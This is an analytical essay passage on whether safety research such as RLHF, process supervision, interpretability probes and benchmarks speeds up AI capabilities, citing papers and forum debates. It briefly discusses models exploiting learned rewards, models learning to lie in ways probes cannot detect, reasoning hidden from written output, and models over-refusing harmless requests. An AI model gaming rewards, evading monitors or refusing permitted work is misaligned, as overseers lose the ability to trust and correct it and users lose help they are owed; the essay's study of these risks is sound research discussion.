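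ChatGPT also had a better interface. OpenAI had already been selling access to models that followed instructions, mostly to developers, and these had caused far less excitement. This supports Christiano's view that the free chat window mattered more than the training method. But one participant who had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 found ChatGPT far better from its first day. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT within days of each other, so we can't tell from the public reaction how much each change contributed. Habryka's initial claim that RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT seems too strong, but it also seems wrong to say that RLHF had no effect.

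### Whether others would soon have built it

Christiano was confident that somebody would have applied reinforcement learning to language models once doing so was worthwhile. He pointed to John Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist whose team, he believed, had built ChatGPT. Habryka found the example unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety and might not have done the work if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Habryka added that the only other laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

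Each of them has some support in the published record. Learning from preferences was several years old by 2017. By 2022 other groups had trained models to follow instructions by supervised learning on public collections of language tasks. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on two of these collections, and their contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. So other groups were pursuing the same goal, but their method worked less well for OpenAI's customers.

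Suppose Christiano is right and RLHF was inevitable. One commenter replied that his work must then have been neutral, because the benefits were inevitable too, and that if it was not inevitable, the work was harmful. Christiano answered that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner. If safety researchers got the method T₁ months early and AI companies got it T₂ months early, the net effect is:

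net effect = (benefit per month × T₁) − (harm per month × T₂)

If early work on RLHF made it available sooner by the same amount of time for safety researchers and for companies, the method's inevitability shrinks the benefit and the harm in the same proportion and cannot change which is larger. But the two amounts may well differ. Christiano's team worked on RLHF years before it was commercially important. Without them, safety researchers might have had to wait another three years for it, and companies perhaps only another six months. The team's work would then be responsible for three years of benefit and six months of harm. I think this is the best form of the inevitability defence, because it explains how early work on an inevitable method could still do much more good than harm.

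The weak point in this argument is the benefit per month. Christiano hoped to build more ambitious methods on top of RLHF, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He concedes that most of this follow-up work did not succeed with models of GPT-3's generation, and that he had underestimated the necessary model size by a factor of about a hundred. Safety researchers could therefore have waited and spent the time on something else. He calls this the most compelling argument against the RLHF work having had much impact. If the early years of work did little for safety, even a short acceleration of commercial AI could outweigh the benefit.

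Christiano also thinks critics would have a stronger case for harm if they focused on the fact that people motivated by safety helped to train large language models at all. Anthropic's founders have since recalled that OpenAI's safety team did early research on how models improve with size, partly to forecast AI progress.

### AI feedback and step-by-step supervision

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so researchers soon looked for substitutes. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, from 2022, a model compares responses using written principles, replacing some of the human judges. AI feedback makes it cheaper to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but also to do almost anything else that a model can judge.

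Process supervision, which also grew out of human feedback training, has judges check every step of a model's reasoning. Outcome supervision checks only the final answer, so it rewards a model that reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem through bad reasoning. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a reward model learned to predict whether each step was correct. Its score for a whole solution was the product of the probabilities for the steps, so a solution with ten steps, each 95% likely to be right, scored about 0.60.

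For each test problem, a language model wrote many solutions and the reward model chose one. With process supervision, the chosen solution had the right answer 78.2% of the time, against about 72% with outcome supervision. The two reward models had learned from different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer test on smaller models, using their large reward model in place of the human judges. Process supervision again produced better results. Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain from process supervision at about 8.

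OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented this as an advance in safety as well as performance, because process supervision rewards reasoning that people have approved and can follow. The paper argued that since the method also improved results, it had a "negative alignment tax", at least in mathematics, which would make developers more willing to adopt it. But the experiments measured only whether answers were correct, not whether the method made a model more honest or easier to control. The researchers also did not use it to train the model that wrote the solutions.

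By definition, an alignment method with a negative alignment tax also makes models more capable. Developers adopt such a method without persuasion, which is good if it really makes models safer. If the safety benefit turns out to be small, the method mainly advances capabilities.

### What is documented about reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, became a major source of AI progress after OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024. Their clearest link to process supervision is through the people involved. Hunter Lightman, the first author of *Let's Verify Step by Step*, belonged to MathGen, an OpenAI team that taught models mathematics, and news coverage credits the team with an important part in creating reasoning models. When he and his colleague Noam Brown discussed the origins of o1 in an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Brown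 recalled years of research, much of which had led nowhere. A later member of MathGen told Scientific American how the team prepared a model for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained o1 with step-by-step rewards. The best-documented early reasoning model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained without them. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, DeepSeek first trained a version with rewards based only on fixed rules, which checked whether an answer matched the expected one or a program ran. DeepSeek had also tried rewarding individual steps but gave up, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), because it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, hard to judge whether a step is correct, and easy for a model to exploit a learned judge.

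DeepSeek's model nevertheless performed about as well as a version of o1 on reasoning tasks, so process supervision was evidently not necessary to build a strong reasoning model. It may still have helped OpenAI build one first, and DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing that such a model was possible. Researchers are still working on process supervision. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still rewards only outcomes and that step-by-step scores are often noisy, but they propose using such scores to penalise errors more precisely.

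### RLHF's value for safety in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use preference training on reasoning models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes how DeepSeek added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety to the fixed rules in the last stage of training its full model. According to the survey, this was feasible only after earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. Preference training is now often the final step for a model whose most impressive abilities come from other sources, which weakens the claim that preference training drives current progress.

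The main weakness of human feedback training as a safety method is that a model can exploit the learned reward, a problem Christiano and colleagues already had to guard against in 2017. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) warns that this becomes more likely as training goes on, and expresses hope that someone will develop a more robust reward. Fixed rules avoid the problem in mathematics and programming, but they are little help in deciding whether advice is honest or a plan is safe, the judgments that matter most for alignment.

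Opinions about further work differ accordingly. One sceptic on LessWrong values the first few RLHF papers but would regard a new one that halved the data required as basically a capabilities paper. In a later debate about Anthropic's Claude models, another commenter complained that critics were attacking an old form of RLHF that nobody had used for over a year, and should examine its successors instead. Christiano said in 2023 that work on RLHF needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. Cheaper preference training does not meet this standard, because every developer can use it for any purpose. A way to train models to answer correctly when human judges can't easily tell which answers are right would meet it, but would probably make the models more capable too.

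## Interpretability and the design of better models

Human feedback training improved language models without revealing how they work. Interpretability research tries to find that out, and it might suggest a better architecture (the arrangement of a network's parts) or show why a model learned the wrong thing from its training. It can also supply a training signal, because a model's internal activity sometimes contains information that its answers don't.

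### From induction heads to H3

The best-documented case concerns architecture. Most large language models are Transformers, which process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). Components called attention heads let each token draw on information from earlier ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a paper from Anthropic, describes heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and the word "Ada" comes up again, such a head retrieves what followed the first "Ada" and makes "Lovelace" more likely to come next. The paper argues that these heads play a major part in a model's general ability to learn from the text it is given, even in large models.

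Later work supports this, at least for artificial patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that switching off the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and made one with 3 billion do much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

Attention requires a lot of computation because it compares every token with every other, so a text twice as long needs four times as many comparisons. A state space model carries a running summary forward, and its computation grows only a little faster than the length of the text. But in 2022 such models were worse at language than attention models. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two small tests to find out why. The first, the induction head test, came from Anthropic's work. A special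 symbol appears in a string of tokens and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed it the first time. The second, associative recall, came from a 2016 paper. The model is given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and must answer "2" when "a" appears again.

| Two-layer model | Induction head test | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% |
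| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Attention | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the existing state space models lacked two abilities: remembering what came after a particular event, and comparing tokens across a text. They designed a new layer, H3, to provide both. It computes three signals from the text, Q, K and V, and combines them by multiplication:

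output = Q × long memory(short memory(K) × V)

The short memory holds the last few tokens. Multiplying its contents by V lets a value such as "2" through only if the right key, "a", came just before it. The long memory then stores the value, and multiplying by Q retrieves it when "a" appears again.

The new layer also helped with real text. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Among models with about 125 million parameters, H3 scored 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a Transformer and 24.0 and 24.9 for the older state space models. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers scored 19.6, better than the Transformer. Fu and colleagues built hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and a 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar Transformer.

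Interpretability deserves only part of the credit. Gated State Spaces barely beat guessing on the borrowed test, which made the weakness very clear, but the 2016 test also showed a gap and might have led to the same diagnosis. The speed comes from the running summary, which state space models already had. Most of the hybrid's lead over the Transformer came from mixing the two kinds of layer. A hybrid made with the older Gated State Spaces layer scored 19.8, so H3 accounts for only 0.2 of the 1.0-point lead.

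Hyena, a later design, built on H3 and also drew on the induction heads paper, according to the forum post *Interpretability externalities case study*. *Mamba* (2023) tests another state space model on the induction head task, and *Geometric SSM* (2025) introduces a harder version in which the trigger is several tokens long. Designers therefore still use a test that came from Anthropic's work.

Effects on the leading models are harder to show. In 2023, a commenter under the case study, evidently the researcher Lawrence Chan, knew of no real capability advances from work of this kind, "especially not any that have persisted with scaling". Companies seldom publish their architectures in detail, so outsiders can't easily tell whether this is still true. Even if a leading model now used a descendant of H3, someone would still have to work out how much the induction head test had contributed.

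### The argument about publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) partly out of concern about H3. (Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the computations inside a network.) They knew of two capabilities papers whose researchers confirmed that the work on induction heads had been a core motivation. They also expected interpretability tools to speed up ordinary development, because an engineer who can check whether a model has learned a concept needs less trial and error.

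Hobbhahn and Chan nevertheless think publication is good unless it advances capabilities more than alignment. Alignment probably needs many people building on one another's work, and publishing brings in newcomers and exposes mistakes. But most people who read a machine learning paper care more about capabilities, and nobody can take back a published idea. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest showing the riskiest results to a few trusted people first.

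Nate Soares supported interpretability research in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), and did not think the field was close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities. But he expected that if the research ever succeeded enough to matter, it would lead to serious capability gains "before it saves us", and that researchers would have to stop publishing before those gains arrived. He wanted them to share their work freely within a network whose members promise not to use it to build stronger AI.

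One commenter replied to Soares that secrecy has greater downsides than he acknowledges, because interpretability depends partly on software tools, which improve when thousands of people use them and report problems. The commenter would accept AI being six months more advanced in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. That trade is reasonable if the tools would let people find dangerous behaviour, but the tools available in 2023 could not do this.

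People on both sides also appeal to the fact that far more researchers work on capabilities than on interpretability. One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* argues for publishing because a new result adds a lot to a small field and very little to a huge one. A critic commenting on the case study argues against publishing because the larger group will find most of the uses. Someone replies to the critic that the number of uses is a poor guide to their value. If there are already many ways to make models more capable, one more may add nothing, but a single workable approach to an unsolved alignment problem could be hugely valuable. This reply seems right, but it doesn't show that interpretability will produce such an approach.

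### Gains from scale and tinkering

The strongest evidence for publishing is historical. Hobbhahn and Chan say that most capability advances came from high-level insights plus trial and error, and that very few came from detailed study of particular networks. Stephen Casper, one of the researchers they consulted, adds that methods for making networks more interpretable usually make them perform worse. In a comment on H3 that appears to be his, Chan cites the "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods using more computing power tend to beat clever designs. He allows a few exceptions, such as attention and the skip connections that carry signals past a layer.

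Whether interpretability has contributed little to capabilities depends on what counts as interpretability. Chris Potts of Stanford argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements. His examples include work on attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention for no obvious reason. Much of this analysis was informal and mixed with guesswork, unlike the careful tracing of circuits that Hobbhahn and Chan had in mind. If Potts is right to count it as interpretability, then interpretability has already helped capabilities considerably, and only circuit tracing has had little effect on them.

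The balance could also shift as models grow larger, because trying out changes becomes more expensive and developers have more reason to look for ideas in interpretability. A commenter under Soares's post passes on this argument from a conversation with Oliver Habryka and others.

### Training on internal signals

By 2026 some researchers were using interpretability directly in training. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried to stop a language model from hallucinating, or stating falsehoods as fact. Checking every claim with a large model and a web search is slow and costly, so they used probes, small classifiers that detect a concept in a model's internal activity.

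The researchers started with the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. A stronger model with web search labelled the claims in Gemma's answers as supported or false, and they trained probes to predict those labels. When a probe flags a claim, Gemma has to keep it, retract it or correct it. Other probes then estimate whether the retraction or correction fixed the problem, and their scores are used as rewards to train Gemma with reinforcement learning.

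The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while Gemma was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. Gemma made about 63 checkable claims per answer both before and after training, so the improvement did not come simply from claiming less. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 using the stronger model with web search.

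Gemma's scores on standard tests hardly changed, so there is no sign that the training improved its general ability. But a model that makes fewer things up is easier to sell, and the method could apply to other qualities that take a lot of work to check. The probes were also much better at picking good corrections than Gemma was when asked to grade them in words. Training on internal signals might therefore bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't show.

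Goodfire aims to go further and choose what a model learns from its training data. Its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* imagines training a model on mathematics written in the voice of a pirate, which would ordinarily teach it both the mathematics and the voice. Goodfire wants to break each training update into parts that people can understand, then keep the mathematics and discard the voice. It hopes this will give people more control over a model's values. It also expects models to learn from fewer examples and developers to get far more out of the same computing power, which would be a large capability gain if it happened. *From Insight to Action* (2026) pursues a related idea, using a model's internal features to choose its training data.

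These developments show how hard it is to predict which topics are risky. In 2023 Hobbhahn and Chan thought probing seemed less risky than more fundamental work because it usually had no major implications, but three years later probes were the basis of a new training method.

### Whether training spoils the safety check

Using interpretability in training could do harm even if it never made a model more capable. Suppose a probe detects lying, and a company penalises its model whenever the probe fires. The model might learn to stop lying, or it might learn to lie in a way the probe can't detect. The probe would stop firing in both cases, so the company could no longer use it to tell which had happened. Some safety researchers therefore call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique" and want to reserve interpretability for testing finished models. The forum post *Goodfire and Training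 on Interpretability* applies the objection to Goodfire's plans, but expresses uncertainty about whether choosing among parts of an update avoids the problem.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, defends research on the technique in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). All training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and he sees no basic reason to rule out measures taken inside the model. He expects the danger to depend on how the training is done. Developers who train against one fixed probe can probably train a working replacement afterwards, but if they keep updating the probe during training, the model may eventually become hard to probe at all. He also thinks leading companies would adopt the technique only for a major gain, because it would be awkward to add to their systems.

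A critic replies that an engineer could add it in a few days. Another fears that companies will assume a useful method is harmless until somebody proves otherwise. Nanda agrees that measuring the damage is a high priority, but adds that nobody has yet shown that interpretability is a reliable test, so there may be less reliability to lose than critics suppose.

The Gemma experiment offers some reassurance. Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, which makes them harder to fool. After training, the probes worked about as well on the new model as on the original. But the researchers warn that this might change with more training. Hallucination is also a fairly gentle test, because Gemma had no plan that depended on hiding its mistakes. A model that was deceiving its developers would have such a plan, and the experiment can't show whether a probe for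 deception would still work after similar training.

Goodfire suggests training with some interpretability tools and testing with others. This would help only if the tools fail in different ways, and the company concedes that many of them share assumptions about how models represent ideas. If training made the tools unreliable, the loss would matter more now because developers can learn less from a model's written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

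### What a small spillover implies

Hobbhahn and Chan suspect that the more useful interpretability is for alignment, the more it will advance capabilities. A simple formula shows what would follow. Let u be how well the field succeeds, b the safety benefit per unit of success and h the harm from spillovers per unit:

net effect = (b − h) × u

If u is close to zero, so are the benefit and the harm, whatever the values of b and h. A record of little harm would then show that the field had achieved little so far, but not whether success would be good or bad. The record would be reassuring only if interpretability had substantially improved safety over the same period, and in 2023 even its supporters did not believe it had. Nanda told Hobbhahn and Chan that interpretability had done little for either alignment or capabilities, "mostly because we aren't very good at it".

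The harm may come before the benefit, however, as Soares fears. Ruling out deception could require a nearly complete understanding of a model, while a partial understanding is enough to improve an architecture. Interpretability teams' shift towards more modest safety tools makes an early benefit more likely. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards catching misbehaviour during training and tracing its causes.

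Interpretability research shows signs of becoming more successful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He found that in an older image model, ordinary changes meant to help the deep layers learn had also made almost every neuron in the last layer easy to interpret. This supports the idea that understanding and capability tend to rise together, although here the engineering came before the understanding.

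OpenAI considered buying the interpretability startup Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (2026). While OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches, its leaders were talking to Goodfire, so the interest was at least partly about safety. But OpenAI could use the same expertise to improve its models. Interpretability added little to capabilities when the field was much weaker, but that is poor evidence about how large the improvement would be now.

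## Evaluations and benchmarks as targets for developers

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) argues that sharing evaluations is unlikely to advance the most capable AI directly, because an evaluation only measures a model that already exists, while interpretability might suggest how to build a better one. But it also warns that tests and the methods behind them can help somebody build a more dangerous system.

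### How testing can speed AI up or slow it down

Once a test is published, developers can try many changes to a model and keep the ones that raise its score. If a computer can grade the answers, they can also use the grade as the reward in reinforcement learning. Someone who wants a model to have a dangerous ability could use a test of that ability in the same ways.

Developers can also reuse the evaluators' methods. To find out how much harm a model could do, evaluators have to draw out its full abilities with better prompts, tools and software for working in steps, a process called elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by METR that on some tasks, better elicitation improved performance much more than a newer version of the model did. A company could put the same improvements into a product. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that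 a $7,500 prize pool attracted AI entries that solved nearly every challenge in a hacking contest, and recommends such contests to leading laboratories as a cheap way to find overlooked abilities. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cautions that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share.

Even a test that no developer uses can speed up AI development if its results impress investors or alarm a rival company. But results can also slow development if a company has promised stronger safeguards once a model passes some threshold, or delays a release to fix what the testers found. A measured result may also persuade a government that an argument alone would not. Much depends on how good the test is, since a rushed one can miss the ability that should have triggered a safeguard. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models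 For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies increasingly rely on outside evaluators before release but often give them limited access and little time.

### How "Safetywashing" measured the overlap

If safety benchmarks mostly measure general ability, a developer who aims at them will mostly make its AI more capable. *Safetywashing*, from the Center for AI Safety, tested whether the benchmarks mostly measure general ability, using 26 chat models and, separately, 27 base models, which have learned to predict text but not to hold conversations.

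The researchers first gave each model a general capability score. They took its results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each benchmark so that the average model scored 0 and the spread was the same on all of them. They then added up the rescaled results, giving each benchmark a weight:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is a model's rescaled result on a benchmark and w is that benchmark's weight. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, chooses the weights that spread the models' scores out as much as possible. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among chat models and 78.3% among base models. The chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 or below, for a tiny Qwen model, to at least 4.85, for a large Mixtral model.

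The paper then ranked the chat models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with safer models ranked higher, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical, 0% means they have no consistent relationship, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The paper counts anything below 40% as low.

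| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG attacks | Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards | −28.4% |
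| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half the benchmarks closely tracked capability. It was hard to guess in advance which ones would, and sometimes it depended on the formula used to measure a property. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure of this, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, but another, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score adds calibration error to a term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right, so a model that learns more facts can improve its score while remaining just as overconfident.

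### What a high correlation means

A high correlation means the benchmark ranks models much as a test of general ability would, so a higher score is poor evidence that the developer did anything extra for safety. It also suggests that safety researchers could leave the problem to ordinary progress and work instead on problems that get worse as models grow.

TruthfulQA scores correlate with capability across models, but this does not show that research on the benchmark made AI more capable, because the models compared differ in many ways. A developer could teach a single model to avoid common misconceptions without improving its mathematics, and TruthfulQA scores would still track capability across models. To find out whether a safety method improves a model's other abilities, researchers would have to test those abilities before and after applying it. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, and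 some scores fell.

The correlation may partly reflect timing. Newer models tend to have had both more computing power and more safety training, so two unrelated improvements could produce matching rankings. The same doubt applies to the general capability score. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examined 421 models and found that a single component explained 79.4% of the variation across twelve benchmarks, but it notes that several separate abilities improving together over time would produce the same pattern.

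A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, and a strongly negative one needs careful interpretation. *Safetywashing* concludes that developers can't easily use tests of weapons knowledge to pass off a more capable model as a safer one, because more capable models score worse on them. But if the biosecurity test's scoring is reversed, so that more knowledge earns a higher score, it tracks capability about as closely as any benchmark in the paper's table. That makes it an excellent target for someone who wants a more dangerous model. The paper's method detects misleading claims about safety, but a benchmark that passes can still be risky to publish.

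### Results on newer models

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), the closest thing to a replication, Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with one another, though for privacy and unsafe behaviour the correlation with capability was negative. In one widely reported bias test, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may get it wrong through poor reasoning as easily as through prejudice. Accuracy on this test correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. The overall findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

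Refusal was an exception. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too. A developer who targets only a refusal score can therefore raise it by making the model less useful, without making it more capable.

Some newer benchmarks are designed to measure safety separately from ability. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressured models to make a false statement, then asked about the same fact neutrally to learn what they believed. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accurate beliefs and −59.9% with honesty, so a developer could not improve its honesty score just by training a larger model. Similarly, *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and a score for not choosing dangerous actions.

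How closely a safety benchmark for AI agents tracks general capability can depend on the scoring rule. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. Its main score had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16 with the same test. The second correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.16 when the researchers increased the number of models from nine to 20, so correlations from a handful of models are unreliable. Answering "unsafe" every time also earned a better main score than five of the 21 models with usable results.

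The general finding that some but not all safety benchmarks largely measure capability also holds for newer models. None of these studies measured how much developers' work on a benchmark sped up AI development.

### METR's measure of task length

The best-known evaluation of general ability comes from METR, whose staff also assessed the pace of research at Anthropic. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR fits a curve of this form:

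P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the time horizon and b describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a four-hour task. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run by itself.

In March 2025 the best models had a task-completion time horizon of around 50 minutes, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the tasks were too easy, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. In November METR added longer, more open-ended tasks, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). One new task was to design an AI evaluation.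 METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

People use the resulting graph for very different purposes. Safety researchers use it to judge what a model might be able to do and to plan their work. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists cite it as evidence that very general AI is near, while people worried about safety cite it as evidence that catastrophe is approaching. Investors also use it. The venture capital firm Sequoia cited METR's figures in its January 2026 essay *2026*, which called the performance of such agents the "one exponential curve to bet on".

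*measuring is not enough anymore*, a forum post by someone who built one of METR's tasks, argues that this attention does net harm. It compares METR's graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies came to treat that trend as a schedule and invested to keep up with it. The post suggests that the graph may be having a similar effect, even if no laboratory trains on the tasks.

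A commenter replies that the graph could not have affected models released before March 2025, and that known scaling laws determine progress regardless of what anyone wants. The first point is right, but the second misses the argument, because scaling laws describe what a given amount of computing power will achieve, and how much of it companies buy depends on what investors believe.

METR's graph may also attract more money than the technology justifies if investors mistake success on tidy test problems for success at ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares task lengths estimated from METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

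### Whether developers aim at METR's measure

Developers could use METR's tasks as targets. METR keeps many tasks private, but *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR has published descriptions of a large group of them. For tasks lasting a few hours, most descriptions concern hacking contests or machine learning engineering, and a company could train on similar problems. OpenAI has said publicly that it targets these skills. METR's choice of tasks might even help developers. METR (2026) says that it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years, which is roughly what a developer would want from a list of goals.

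None of this shows that the measure changed what anyone built. Programming assistants make money, so companies would have trained models to program anyway. One METR researcher argues that if the graph's main effect were to encourage investment in self-improving AI, companies would be asking METR how to make models better agents, and their plans would name a target horizon for a particular quarter. The researcher sees no sign of either. An employee of a leading laboratory says the laboratory cares about long tasks and AI research for reasons that have nothing to do with METR's benchmark. Both people have an interest in the answer, and neither argument rules out a modest effect.

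Influence that seems obvious can turn out not to exist. *AI 2027*'s authors had formed their views and written most of that widely read forecast of rapid progress before METR published its graph, yet a commenter on *measuring is not enough anymore* says that the graph affected the forecast.

### From evaluation to training environments

People who learn to build good tests can use the same skill to train AI. In April 2025 three employees of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, left to found a company called Mechanize. One of them, Besiroglu, had co-founded Epoch in 2022 (Dyos 2025, *A tech founder is getting skewered online*). Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced that Mechanize would create simulated workplaces and evaluations covering everything people do in their jobs, so that AI agents could learn to do it through reinforcement learning. They said they aimed to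 automate the whole economy, and they put American workers' pay at around $18 trillion a year. According to Signalbase, which covers startup funding, Mechanize has raised $9.1 million and sells training environments to leading AI laboratories.

The move was natural because a training environment and an automated evaluation have much the same parts: a task, tools for attempting it and a program that grades the result. Evaluators can therefore apply their knowledge directly to building training environments. This made several Epoch supporters unhappy, since much of its funding had come from Open Philanthropy, which also paid for work on AI safety.

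Mechanize is a clear example of people moving from measuring AI to improving it, but it doesn't show how much Epoch contributed. The founders might have started a similar company without having worked there, and other firms might have sold the laboratories similar environments. Job changes alone are even weaker evidence. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* notes that one contributor had since moved from METR to Anthropic, but that person could have gone there to work on safety.

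### An evaluation that changed a release

The clearest case on the other side is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic had promised stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its tests had ruled this out for earlier models, but Anthropic said it could no longer rule it out for Opus 4, so it released the model with stronger security and extra protection against misuse.

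The Opus 4 case is better evidence of cause and effect than anything on METR's graph. Anthropic said beforehand what kind of result would lead it to act, and afterwards it cited the result as its reason. Sequoia's essay shows only that an investor found the graph persuasive, not that the firm invested more because of it. But we can't tell from the Opus 4 case how much harm the safeguards prevented, and the evaluation did not stop the release.

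A law is harder to trace to a test result because many other things influence legislators. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. This makes evaluations part of regulation and could give later results more force, but it does not show that an earlier result persuaded anyone to regulate.

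The difference in evidence may also come from what companies choose to publish. A company has good reason to announce a new safeguard but little reason to reveal which benchmarks guided its training. It may also keep quiet about delaying a model after a worrying test. The best-documented effect of evaluations is therefore beneficial, but that is only weak evidence that their benefits outweigh their harms.

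## Safety results that clear the way for release

Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4 may have got the model to customers sooner, even though they did not make it more capable. When safety work removes an obstacle to release, the company may ship the product with its other dangers intact. Suppose a chatbot would help people make poisons and also gives bad advice that nobody has noticed. Once a filter blocks the questions about poisons, the company can sell the chatbot, and millions of people may start to follow the bad advice.

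### Problems that leaders can see

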